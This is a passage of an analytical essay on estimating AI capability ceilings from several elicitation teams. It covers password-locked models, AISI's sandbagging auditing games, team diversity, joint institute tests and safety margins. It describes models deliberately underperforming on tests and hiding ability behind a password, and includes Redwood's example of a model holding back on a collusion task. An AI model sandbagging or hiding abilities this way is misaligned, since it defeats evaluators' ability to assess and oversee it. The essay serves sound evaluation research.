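Knowing the answers also helped the researchers check the scoring. Claude Code's fixes for 53 flaws passed the automatic checks, but experts found that the fixes for 20 of these flaws were wrong, for example because they hid the symptom and left the cause. On the automatic checks alone, Claude Code would have scored 84 percent instead of 52, and the specialized agent 90 percent instead of 49. Any ceiling estimated from the automatic scores would have been too high, and the agents' close agreement would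 have made it look reliable.

### How natural the planted flaws were

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Briand and colleagues trace this objection to early work on software reliability, and some features of the contest support it. In 32 of the 48 scored tasks, the systems only had to examine a recent change to the software. Changes with planted flaws were at most about 1,400 lines long, while those without any ran from 3,200 to over a million. Of the 22 flaws that teams found and fuzzing missed, 15 were in these recent changes. A few flaws contained a telltale label, and deleting the labeled code fixed them.

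Other planted flaws had more elaborate settings. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), by the maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, describes a task for which the organizers wrote support for a new protocol. The contest doesn't show whether a flaw in newly written code is as hard to find as one that has survived years of use.

The systems also found real flaws. DARPA initially reported 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained, so these counts can't be compared with a true total.

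The teams also chose different language models, so their results don't show the ceiling of any single model. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* includes all seven systems, the tasks and the scoring software, so someone could run the systems on one model and compare each estimate with the 63 planted flaws. However, the answers might be in newer models' training data.

### Models that hide a known ability

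*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a way to hide an ability behind a password. The researchers start with a source of weak answers and a source of strong ones, and train a model on both:

problem without the correct password → weak answer

problem with the password before and after it → strong answer

The default password is the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In training, 20 percent of the weak examples have no password and 80 percent have a wrong one, such as a sentence about catching a swordfish. The wrong passwords presumably teach the model to respond only to the right phrase, rather than to any odd sentence in that position. The choice of password made very little difference to the results, either after locking or after elicitation.

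The score with the password shows the minimum ability a tester should be able to recover. The true ceiling could be higher, because better tools might raise that score.

A password-locked model shows why agreement between teams is ambiguous. In an invented example, a model averages 70 with the password and 20 without it. Five teams test it with ordinary prompts, and each score has a standard error of 2.9 points. On average, the best score will be about 23, and adding the gap between the best and second-best scores gives about 25. Even the 95 percent limit for a tail exponent of 1 averages about 60, 10 points below what the model can do.

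If one of the five teams then finds a way around the lock, its score of 70 is about 47 points above the next, and the estimate, which is the best score plus that gap, is 117. If two teams succeed, both score near 70 and the estimate is about 75. The scores of two successful teams are about as close together as those of two that failed, so only someone who knows the password can tell from the scores whether the teams got around the lock.

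Real testers don't have the password and may not know whether a model is locked. AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) put testers in that position. A red team prepared the models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests).

The researchers give no detection rates because there were only ten models and one blue team, and nobody could repeat the game with a team that had learned the answers and was no longer blind. Ten models would have been too few anyway, because even a method that classified all ten correctly could have had a true accuracy as low as 74 percent at 95 percent confidence (0.74^10 is about 0.05). With a single blue team, it was also hard to judge how well each method could have worked if another team had used it.

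The researchers also analyzed the models after learning which ones were sandbagging. They warn that success then is not strong evidence that a method would have worked blind. If someone tries 20 useless methods whose verdicts on ten models are independent coin flips, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one method will be right about eight or more models by luck. The same problem would affect an elicitation team that learned a model's unlocked score and then looked for a method that reached it.

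Automated auditors could repeat such games many times to measure detection rates, but the researchers say these tools still have severe limitations and that people remain better at detecting sandbagging.

A password lock most resembles a refusal habit or a learned tendency to give weak answers, because in each case the model can already produce the better answer. The lock may be easier to undo than such a habit, because it depends on a single phrase, or harder, because its makers trained the model specifically to ignore other phrases. It is a poor stand-in for a missing tool, since a method that removes every password lock could still fail to give GPT-4 Turbo the debugger that Naptime provided.

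## Choosing teams so that their differences are informative

Five teams that all worked on removing password locks would not show what a debugger could add. An organizer can avoid this by deciding which methods the teams use, what they may share and which tasks they all attempt. The relevant theory comes from software engineers who wanted several versions of a program to fail on different inputs.

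### Why separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked what happens when people independently write programs to the same specification. Let the difficulty of an input be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If that share is θ, two independently written programs both fail on the input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

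chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would equal the first term alone. The variance can't be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard, ignoring inputs that practically never occur.

The review *Modelling software design diversity* illustrates this with five invented inputs. One input makes up 99 percent of use, and no program fails on it. On each of the other four, 10 to 70 percent of programs fail. A single program fails 0.58 percent of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0034 percent of the time. Even though nobody copied anyone else's work, they both fail 0.37 percent of the time, about 110 times as often.

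Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programmers who must use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. Each method, here P or Q, then has its own difficulty for each input:

chance that both fail = average difficulty for P × average difficulty for Q + covariance of the two difficulties

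The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, joint failures are rarer than independence predicts. According to the review, Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's experimental programs and a negative one for a second set, but the negative case was rather contrived and took 42 programs to establish.

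### The same idea for elicitation methods

A task's difficulty under an elicitation method is the chance that a team using that method fails it. Suppose a model can solve all 100 tasks in a set. Teams using method P fail 10 percent of the time on 60 of the tasks and 90 percent of the time on the other 40, so they solve 58 on average. Teams using method Q or R also average 58, but each method has a different set of 40 hard tasks. Q's set includes 20 of the tasks that are hard under P, and R's includes none of them.

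P and Q are both strong on 40 tasks, exactly one is strong on another 40, and both are weak on the remaining 20. If one team uses P and the other uses Q, the expected number of tasks that both teams miss is 40 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.09 + 20 × 0.81, or 20.2. It would be 17.6 if the teams' misses were independent.

| Methods of the two teams | Covariance | Tasks both miss | Pooled score | Lincoln–Petersen estimate of solvable tasks |
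|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and P | 0.154 | 33.0 | 67.0 | 69 |
| P and Q | 0.026 | 20.2 | 79.8 | 93 |
| P and R | −0.102 | 7.4 | 92.6 | 144 |

Every team averages 58, so you can't tell from the total scores which pair of methods the organizer chose. But the pooled scores differ by more than 25 points. In the last column, the overlap estimate is too low for P and P and far too high for P and R, as in the earlier examples with easy and hard tasks. A panel with very different methods can therefore be good at finding solvable tasks but bad at estimating how many remain.

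A different method also has to be reasonably good. A fourth method that fails every task 80 percent of the time would have zero covariance with P, but a team using it and a team using P would miss the same 33.6 tasks on average, slightly more than two teams using P. Its average score would have to be above about 21 for it to add more to the pooled score than a second team using P.

### Assigning methods

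An organizer could draw on four kinds of methods: prompting, scaffolds, fine-tuning (further training of the model), and search (sampling many attempts and selecting among them). These plausibly have different weaknesses. For example, fine-tuning may remove a refusal habit that no tool affects, but it can't supply the information that a debugger does.

Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide teams among methods. According to the review, if three methods are equally good and five teams are available, two teams should use the first, two the second and one the third, rather than three teams using the same method. This result applies when one success is enough, as in a pooled score. If a majority of three versions must be right, using different methods can even make failure more likely.

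*An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (Popov, Stankovic and Strigini, 2012) used a large collection of real programs to compare differences required of software developers with those that arise when developers choose freely. Some combinations of requirements made joint failures much rarer, but the gains varied widely between problems, and the study found no simple rule such as "the more diversity the better". An organizer therefore can't assume that four families will do better than two and has to check how much their failures overlap.

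If teams choose their own methods, the most skilled teams may all choose scaffolds, which would make scaffolds look better than they are. Assigning methods at random prevents this, but some teams will then work with a method they barely know and score lower. A compromise is to ask each team which methods it can use well and assign it one of those at random.

### Giving two teams the same method

Repeating a method can be informative, as the first joint test by government AI institutes shows. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B in late 2024.

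| Institute | School math (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | Prompt for reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On the math problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, so the 6.5-point gap in their scores suggested a fault. The institutes compared code and logs and found that they had extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they corrected this, the gap was 1.6 points.

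The American and British institutes deliberately used different prompts for reading comprehension. The American institute scored 9.4 points higher, but it had asked for step-by-step reasoning and also spent more time refining the instructions, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two helped. Three yes-or-no choices (examples, reasoning and detailed instructions) give eight possible prompts. Testing four well-chosen ones is enough to estimate each choice's separate effect, but only if that effect doesn't depend on the other choices.

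Having more than one team use the same method helps separate the effect of the method from the skill of the team. Suppose two teams using method P score 52 and 41, and a team using method Q scores 47. If only the first P team had taken part, P would seem 5 points better than Q. The 11-point gap between the P teams shows that differences in skill, together with noise, can easily produce a 5-point lead.

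A single pair of equally equipped teams gives only a rough idea of how much such teams' scores differ. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With two pairs, it runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate, assuming the spread is the same for both methods. Dividing five teams into groups of two, two and one provides two such pairs but covers only three methods instead of five.

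### Varying budget, tools and access

The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and is described in the network's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third included a test of hacking ability, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

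Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two unnamed open models on 40 professional-level tasks from the benchmark Cybench and 79 from InterCode-CTF. All three started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Python and command-line instructions. Each team then varied different settings, one at a time. A common baseline helps expose faults like the one in the math test.

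| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Fewer successes for one model, no clear effect on the other |
| Two prompts asking for more reasoning | 1 to 6 points lower on InterCode-CTF, no significant effect overall |
| Removing the Python or command-line tool | Slightly lower scores, no significant effect |
| Raising the limit to 5 million tokens | Almost no gain |

These small effects are weak evidence that the models were near their ceilings, because the changes were modest and every run used much the same scaffold. Even when a tool was removed, Python and the command line were still installed, so agents without the Python tool ran Python from the command line, and agents without the command-line tool sent commands through Python. On InterCode-CTF, removing the Python tool raised token use 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. Seah and colleagues suggest removing Python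 itself next time. Two teams with different lists of tools may likewise be using nearly the same method.

Changing one setting at a time also misses improvements that depend on a combination of settings. A prompt that does nothing at one temperature might help at another.

To estimate the effect of the budget, each team can run its setup at a small and a large budget, so that the comparison doesn't depend on differences in skill. Seah's team avoided the extra runs by recording how many tokens each successful attempt had used and counting it as a failure at any budget below that number. One set of runs thus gave an estimate for every smaller budget. These estimates may be too low, since an agent that knows its budget is tight might use fewer tokens.

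In these estimates, gains had largely leveled off before 1 million tokens. One model ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit barely helped. Running out of tokens therefore doesn't show that more tokens would lead to success. A flat curve up to 5 million tokens also doesn't rule out later gains, because some of AISI's tasks took at least 10 million.

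Access is harder to vary within a team. A team can begin with the public interface and later get permission to retrain the model, but it can't then forget what it learned from retraining the model. The organizer therefore has to grant access in stages and record a score at each stage. This takes longer, and for closed models it requires the developer's help.

### When teams may share

Teams need to share ideas at some point to combine the best parts of their methods, but if they share from the start, their scores show little about what each method can do alone. The organizer can therefore keep the teams apart until each has submitted its score, logs and code, and then let them work together. The first scores remain on record even if the teams later find a fault, as Singapore's 89.9 did.

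Keeping teams apart can greatly lower the best score they reach. Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes experiments on innovation policy, summarizes a two-week computational biology contest in which only some programmers could see one another's solutions as they worked. Early sharing steered people efficiently toward improving known approaches but narrowed the search. The 46 active participants who worked without sharing tried 27 approaches and reached a best score of 71, while the 33 who worked with sharing tried 19 and reached 100. There was only one group under each rule, so luck may explain part of the 29-point difference.

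Aircraft makers have faced a similar choice. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, Airbus used several versions of flight software on some aircraft. Boeing decided against this for its 777 because it would have had to restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Separated elicitation teams also can't warn each other that a task is broken, but they can report this to the organizer, who then sends everyone the same correction.

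The second round also tests the estimates made after the first. For example, if teams A to E combine their methods and reach their pooled score of 67, they will exceed the 80 percent limit of 64, which applies only to similar teams working alone.

### Tasks with known answers about reachability

Even a varied panel may fail to get the model to solve some tasks that it could solve. To measure this, the organizer can include tasks that the model is known to solve with permitted methods and within the budget. The developer might have logs of earlier solutions. The teams shouldn't know which tasks these are.

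If the whole panel misses 6 of 20 such tasks, it has missed 30 percent of what was certainly reachable. The 95 percent interval runs from 12 to 54 percent, so 20 tasks give only a rough estimate. Unlike the spread of the scores, the miss rate is direct evidence of a shortfall that all the teams share.

To identify these tasks, someone must first elicit the model successfully, which takes time and may require the developer's access. The sample also leaves out tasks that need a trick nobody has discovered. Even if the panel solves all 20, its teams may still share a large shortfall on the remaining tasks.

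A few impossible tasks can also reveal faulty grading or cheating, because a team's agent can't pass one any other way. These tasks lower the maximum score by a known amount.

### What to record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in 2026. The document treats elicitation as a series of documented experiments. Evaluators should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, including settings they discarded. They should also keep full logs, along with the model version, provider and exact code version.

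The document recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts, with 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. It is written for individual evaluators, leaves most discussion of agents to other guides, and gives no advice on running a panel of independent teams.

All teams on a panel need the same test tasks. If each team chose its own 25 test tasks out of 100, two teams would have only about six in common, too few to compare their failures. A small test set also makes scores noisier. With the mixture of tasks in the earlier example, the standard error of a single run rises from 2.9 points for 100 tasks to 5.8 for 25.

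Evaluators should also check, on the exploratory items, whether their results are broadly consistent with the developer's. This can reveal that a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. In a panel, the organizer should run this check to reduce the risk of a bandwagon effect.

For each task, a success rate over several attempts is much more useful than a single pass or fail. In the third joint exercise, one model both succeeded and failed across its ten attempts on 57 percent of the InterCode-CTF tasks, and the other model had mixed results on 49 percent. With one attempt per task, two identical teams would therefore appear to solve different tasks. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell little after five attempts.

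The organizer also needs a record of who reused what. At least two of the four agents that tied at 19 tasks in Palisade's first competition used Claude Code, so those agents weren't fully independent of each other. With both kinds of record, an analyst can check whether teams using the same method fail the same tasks more often than teams using different methods. If the rates are similar, the assigned methods probably didn't differ in a way that mattered.

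### Who turns up

A panel is only as varied as the teams that agree to join. Petrov and Volkov report how Palisade recruited for its first competition:

| Type of team | Invited | Accepted | Came without an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups working on AI hacking | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading AI companies | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Most of the startups Palisade invited never replied, though Palisade had expected them to want the publicity of beating most human teams. Petrov and Volkov suspect that these companies either serve particular customers and don't need public proof, or already have a reputation from finding real security flaws for rewards. Two of the 14 invited groups accepted, and four others joined uninvited. An organizer who needs two teams for each of four methods may therefore have to invite dozens of groups or pay for the work.

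The prize pool was $7,500. The whole pool would have paid only $15 an hour for CAI's 500 hours of development. The prize was probably enough to attract people who already had an agent or could adapt one in a few days, but it was too small to fund a new method.

A prize for the top score also encourages teams to use whatever already works. To encourage variety, an organizer could divide the reward for each task equally among the teams that solve it. With five teams, a task that only one team solves would pay that team five times as much as a task that everyone solves. Teams might then neglect ordinary tasks, which would lower their individual scores. A team would also receive the full reward if its agent was the only one to copy the answer to a task that no other team solved, so the organizer would have to check the logs of any solution found by only one team before paying for it.

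Testing for dangerous abilities limits the choice of teams further. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible but to withhold sensitive material, such as test data on chemical, biological and cyber threats and details of ways around a model's safeguards. Only a few trusted groups can then take part, and they may have much in common. In the third joint exercise, the institutes used an implementation of Cybench and its agents that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had written, so any weakness in those agents could have lowered all their results.

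## Turning the estimate into a safety margin

Even if an organizer chooses the teams well, their scores don't settle what to do about the model. Developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and someone has to judge whether a model will stay below a threshold once other people find better ways to elicit its abilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between a model's best score and the threshold, to cover whatever the teams missed.

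### What researchers, regulators and developers ask for

Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) set out a requirement they call sufficient elicitation. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks some ability must either elicit performance close to the model's ceiling or know how to extrapolate from the observed score to that ceiling. For the extrapolation, Balesni and colleagues suggest using the record of how elicitation techniques have improved over time. They don't propose using differences between teams.

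It is hard to verify that elicitation has come close to the ceiling, because techniques change too quickly for a fixed list of sufficient steps. The researchers recommend using the best available scaffolding, repeatedly finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and fine-tuning on correct solutions where possible. But even fine-tuning can hide ability. In their example, a model can solve hard physics problems by exact derivation or by simulation. If the training examples contain only derivations, the model will try fewer simulations, and its score may drop if simulation was its strength. Five teams that fine-tuned on the same solutions would share that shortfall.

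The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk of under-elicitation. The elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could do, and the model's tools must at least match those it will have in normal use. Evaluators should get enough time (for example, 20 business days) and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

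Signatories must also leave a safety margin and report it to the EU's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the same text, the margin must account for possible under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The Code gives no number for the margin or formula for calculating it. The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

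Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation and required a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the next threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped both in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict the right buffer. In a review at the time, the company admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low (Anthropic, 2026). The current version of the policy, 3.4, gives no numerical margin and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety.

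OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, and promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

None of these texts uses the spread of scores across teams. The Code comes closest by listing repeated tests under different conditions, including prompts of varying strength, as one way to show that a result is sound. A developer that follows the Code will often have both its own score and an outside evaluator's, but the Code has no guidance on what to infer from the gap.

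### A worked calculation

Suppose that the threshold for teams A to E is 70. Every input below is illustrative, including the weights in the priors, which are probabilities chosen before seeing the scores. The calculation adds three parts:

ceiling = A's score corrected for luck + A's own shortfall + shared shortfall

If we exclude team E's broken setup, correcting for noise lowers A's score from 52 to about 50. The ceiling is therefore above 70 if the two shortfalls total more than 20 points.

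A, B and C started from the same public scaffold, so count the four remaining teams as three independent ones. Suppose that similar teams' scores are uniform over a range of 20 points. Three independent scores would span half of that range on average, or 10 points, and the actual scores from A to D span 11. The best of three teams lands more than d points below the top of the range with probability

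chance that A's own shortfall exceeds d = (1 − d/20)³

which gives an average of 5 points. If the shared shortfall is s, A's own shortfall has to exceed 20 − s for the ceiling to pass 70. Putting 20 − s in place of d gives

chance that the ceiling exceeds 70 = (s/20)³

for s up to 20, and certainty above that. The next table applies this to three priors for s. The optimistic one assumes that the teams probably had no large blind spot in common, and the pessimistic one that they probably did.

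| Shared shortfall | Chance that the ceiling exceeds 70 | Central prior | Optimistic prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 15 | 42% | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| 30 | 100% | 15% | 1% | 40% |
| **Overall chance** | | **22%** | **4%** | **51%** |

The overall chance is the sum of the chances in the second column, each multiplied by its weight. It ranges from 4 to 51 percent across the three cases, even though the five scores are the same in each.

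The other inputs matter less. With the central prior, using A's uncorrected score of 52 raises the original 22 percent to 27, widening the range to 30 points raises it to 31, and making both changes raises it to 37. Counting five independent teams instead of three lowers it to 18. Allowing for the noise that remains in A's corrected score adds only about 1 percentage point.

More data can also improve those inputs, since reruns reduce the noise and more teams show how wide the range is. But even if a thousand similar teams joined and none beat A, the central figure would fall only to 15 percent, the weight the central prior gives to a shared shortfall of 30. The limit is 1 percent for the optimistic prior and 40 percent for the pessimistic one.

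A regulator can also run the calculation backward to get a safety margin. If it accepts at most a 5 percent chance that the ceiling exceeds the threshold, the corrected best score has to be at least about 19 points below the threshold under the optimistic prior, 36 under the central one and 40 under the pessimistic one. Team A's corrected score is 20 points below, so the model passes only under the optimistic prior.

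Past retests can help improve the weights. Some raised scores by more than 80 points, so a 30-point shortfall shared by all the teams deserves some weight, but the published retests are too selective a sample to show how much.

All of this assumes that the budget covers one team's setup and no checker. If someone could run all five setups and submit whichever answer passes the checker, the pooled score of 67 would be within 3 points of the threshold. Chao's lower bound for the same task lists was about 73 solvable tasks, so the threshold would probably be within reach without a new idea, and the calculation above would be far too reassuring.

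### When to stop adding teams

A sixth similar team should add about 0.5 points to the best score. An organizer with money for one more team can compare that with

gain from a different kind of team ≈ q × average shared shortfall

q is the chance that the new team avoids the shared shortfall and otherwise does as well as A. The average shared shortfall under the central prior is 9.25 points, so a different kind of team with q = 1/5 should add about 1.9 points. Such a team is worth hiring even at more than three times the price. At equal cost, a different kind of team is the better choice whenever q is above about 5 percent. Under the optimistic prior, the average shortfall is 3.15 points and that threshold rises to 16 percent.

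But a higher score is useful only if it could change the decision the tests are meant to inform. With the central prior and a 5 percent limit, the organizer should immediately stop hiring similar teams, because they can't bring the chance below 15 percent.

A different kind of team could settle the matter by scoring above 70, once reruns had confirmed the score. If it finds nothing, a large shared shortfall becomes less likely. Suppose each such team has an independent one in five chance of exposing any shared shortfall. After k of them have found nothing,

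chance that the ceiling exceeds 70 = 0.22 × 0.8^k / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8^k)

One failure lowers the chance from 22 to 21 percent, and it takes twelve failures to bring it below 5 percent. Few organizers could find twelve methods that different from one another. Hidden tasks the model is known to be able to solve may be an easier way to check for the shared shortfall.

A sensible rule is to stop testing when no affordable test could move the chance across the limit. If the chance is still above the limit, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed, much as OpenAI has done when it could not rule this out.

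### Whether elicitation can bound risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that elicitation can sometimes bound risk without reaching the highest score anyone could ever get. If the danger is human misuse, the testers only have to be better at eliciting the model than the likely misusers. In Redwood's example, a developer hires 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to try the same thing. The relevant ceiling is therefore the highest score misusers could reach with their budget and access.

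This works only while conditions stay fixed, so the developer has to repeat the tests as new scaffolds appear. Repeating them helps only if the model is still on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, no group of testers can stand in for the whole research community.

Under the rule for similar teams, if five teams test a model and 20 equally capable groups later try to misuse it, there is up to an 80 percent chance (20/25) that at least one of the 20 beats the testers' best score. The testers must therefore also be clearly stronger than the misusers, or at least as numerous as in the contractor example.

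A harder case is a model that performs worse in tests than it would in use. Developers can train it on dangerous tasks to bring out its ability, but the training may not cover the task that matters. Redwood imagines ten such tasks, five for training and five for testing. If colluding with other AI systems is one of the test tasks, the model could hold back on that task alone, and the training would never correct it.

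Redwood worries more about ordinary training failures than about models that cleverly resist training. For example, a model may do best with a strategy that no human would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the experts might make them worse at the tasks.

Experiments with deliberately weakened models help, but they can only show that elicitation recovers an ability the researchers have already seen. Redwood accepts that some underperformance may remain, as long as a safety margin covers it. In its analysis, Redwood doesn't give a way to calculate that margin and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

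Others hold that black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, can never give more than a lower bound on its capability. Barnett and Thiergart's argument that failure is weak evidence of inability supports this view. Someone would need to understand how a model works far better than anyone now does to promise that no future technique will raise its score above 70. This view is right about the scores themselves, since a shortfall shared by all the teams can't be detected from them.

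Developers don't need a guarantee to make a decision. A developer could estimate a range for what the model might do after, say, 100 times as much spending on elicitation, and add safeguards if the top of that range passes the threshold. This works if gains from elicitation follow steady trends, but not if a new method occasionally multiplies a score. Both patterns have occurred: the scaffolds in METR's February comparison performed nearly equally, while GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3.

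Balesni and colleagues take a position in between. They break the risk from scheming into a product of probabilities because this helps organize the argument, but they expect that any actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated. The worked example supports their caution, since changing a disputed prior moved the answer from 4 to 51 percent.

Even so, a rough probability can be enough when the stakes are lopsided. If safeguards would fully prevent the harm, they are worth having whenever

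chance that the ceiling exceeds the threshold > cost of the safeguards / cost of the harm

If the harm would cost 100 times as much as the safeguards, the limit is 1 percent, and the decision under all three priors is to add them. If it would cost 20 times as much, the limit is 5 percent, and the decision depends on the prior. People who disagree about the shared shortfall then have to argue about it openly, which they could avoid if the developer reported only a best score and a margin.

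Developers could also check their probabilities by publishing them and counting how many models later pass the thresholds. Suppose a developer makes 20 independent forecasts, each giving a 5 percent chance that later elicitation will take a model past a threshold. If the forecasts are accurate, four or more models will pass in only about 1.6 percent of such sets, so four passes would be strong evidence that the developer's priors were too optimistic. Finding no passes would be weaker evidence that the priors were sound, because nobody will notice that a model can pass a threshold if it isn't tested again.
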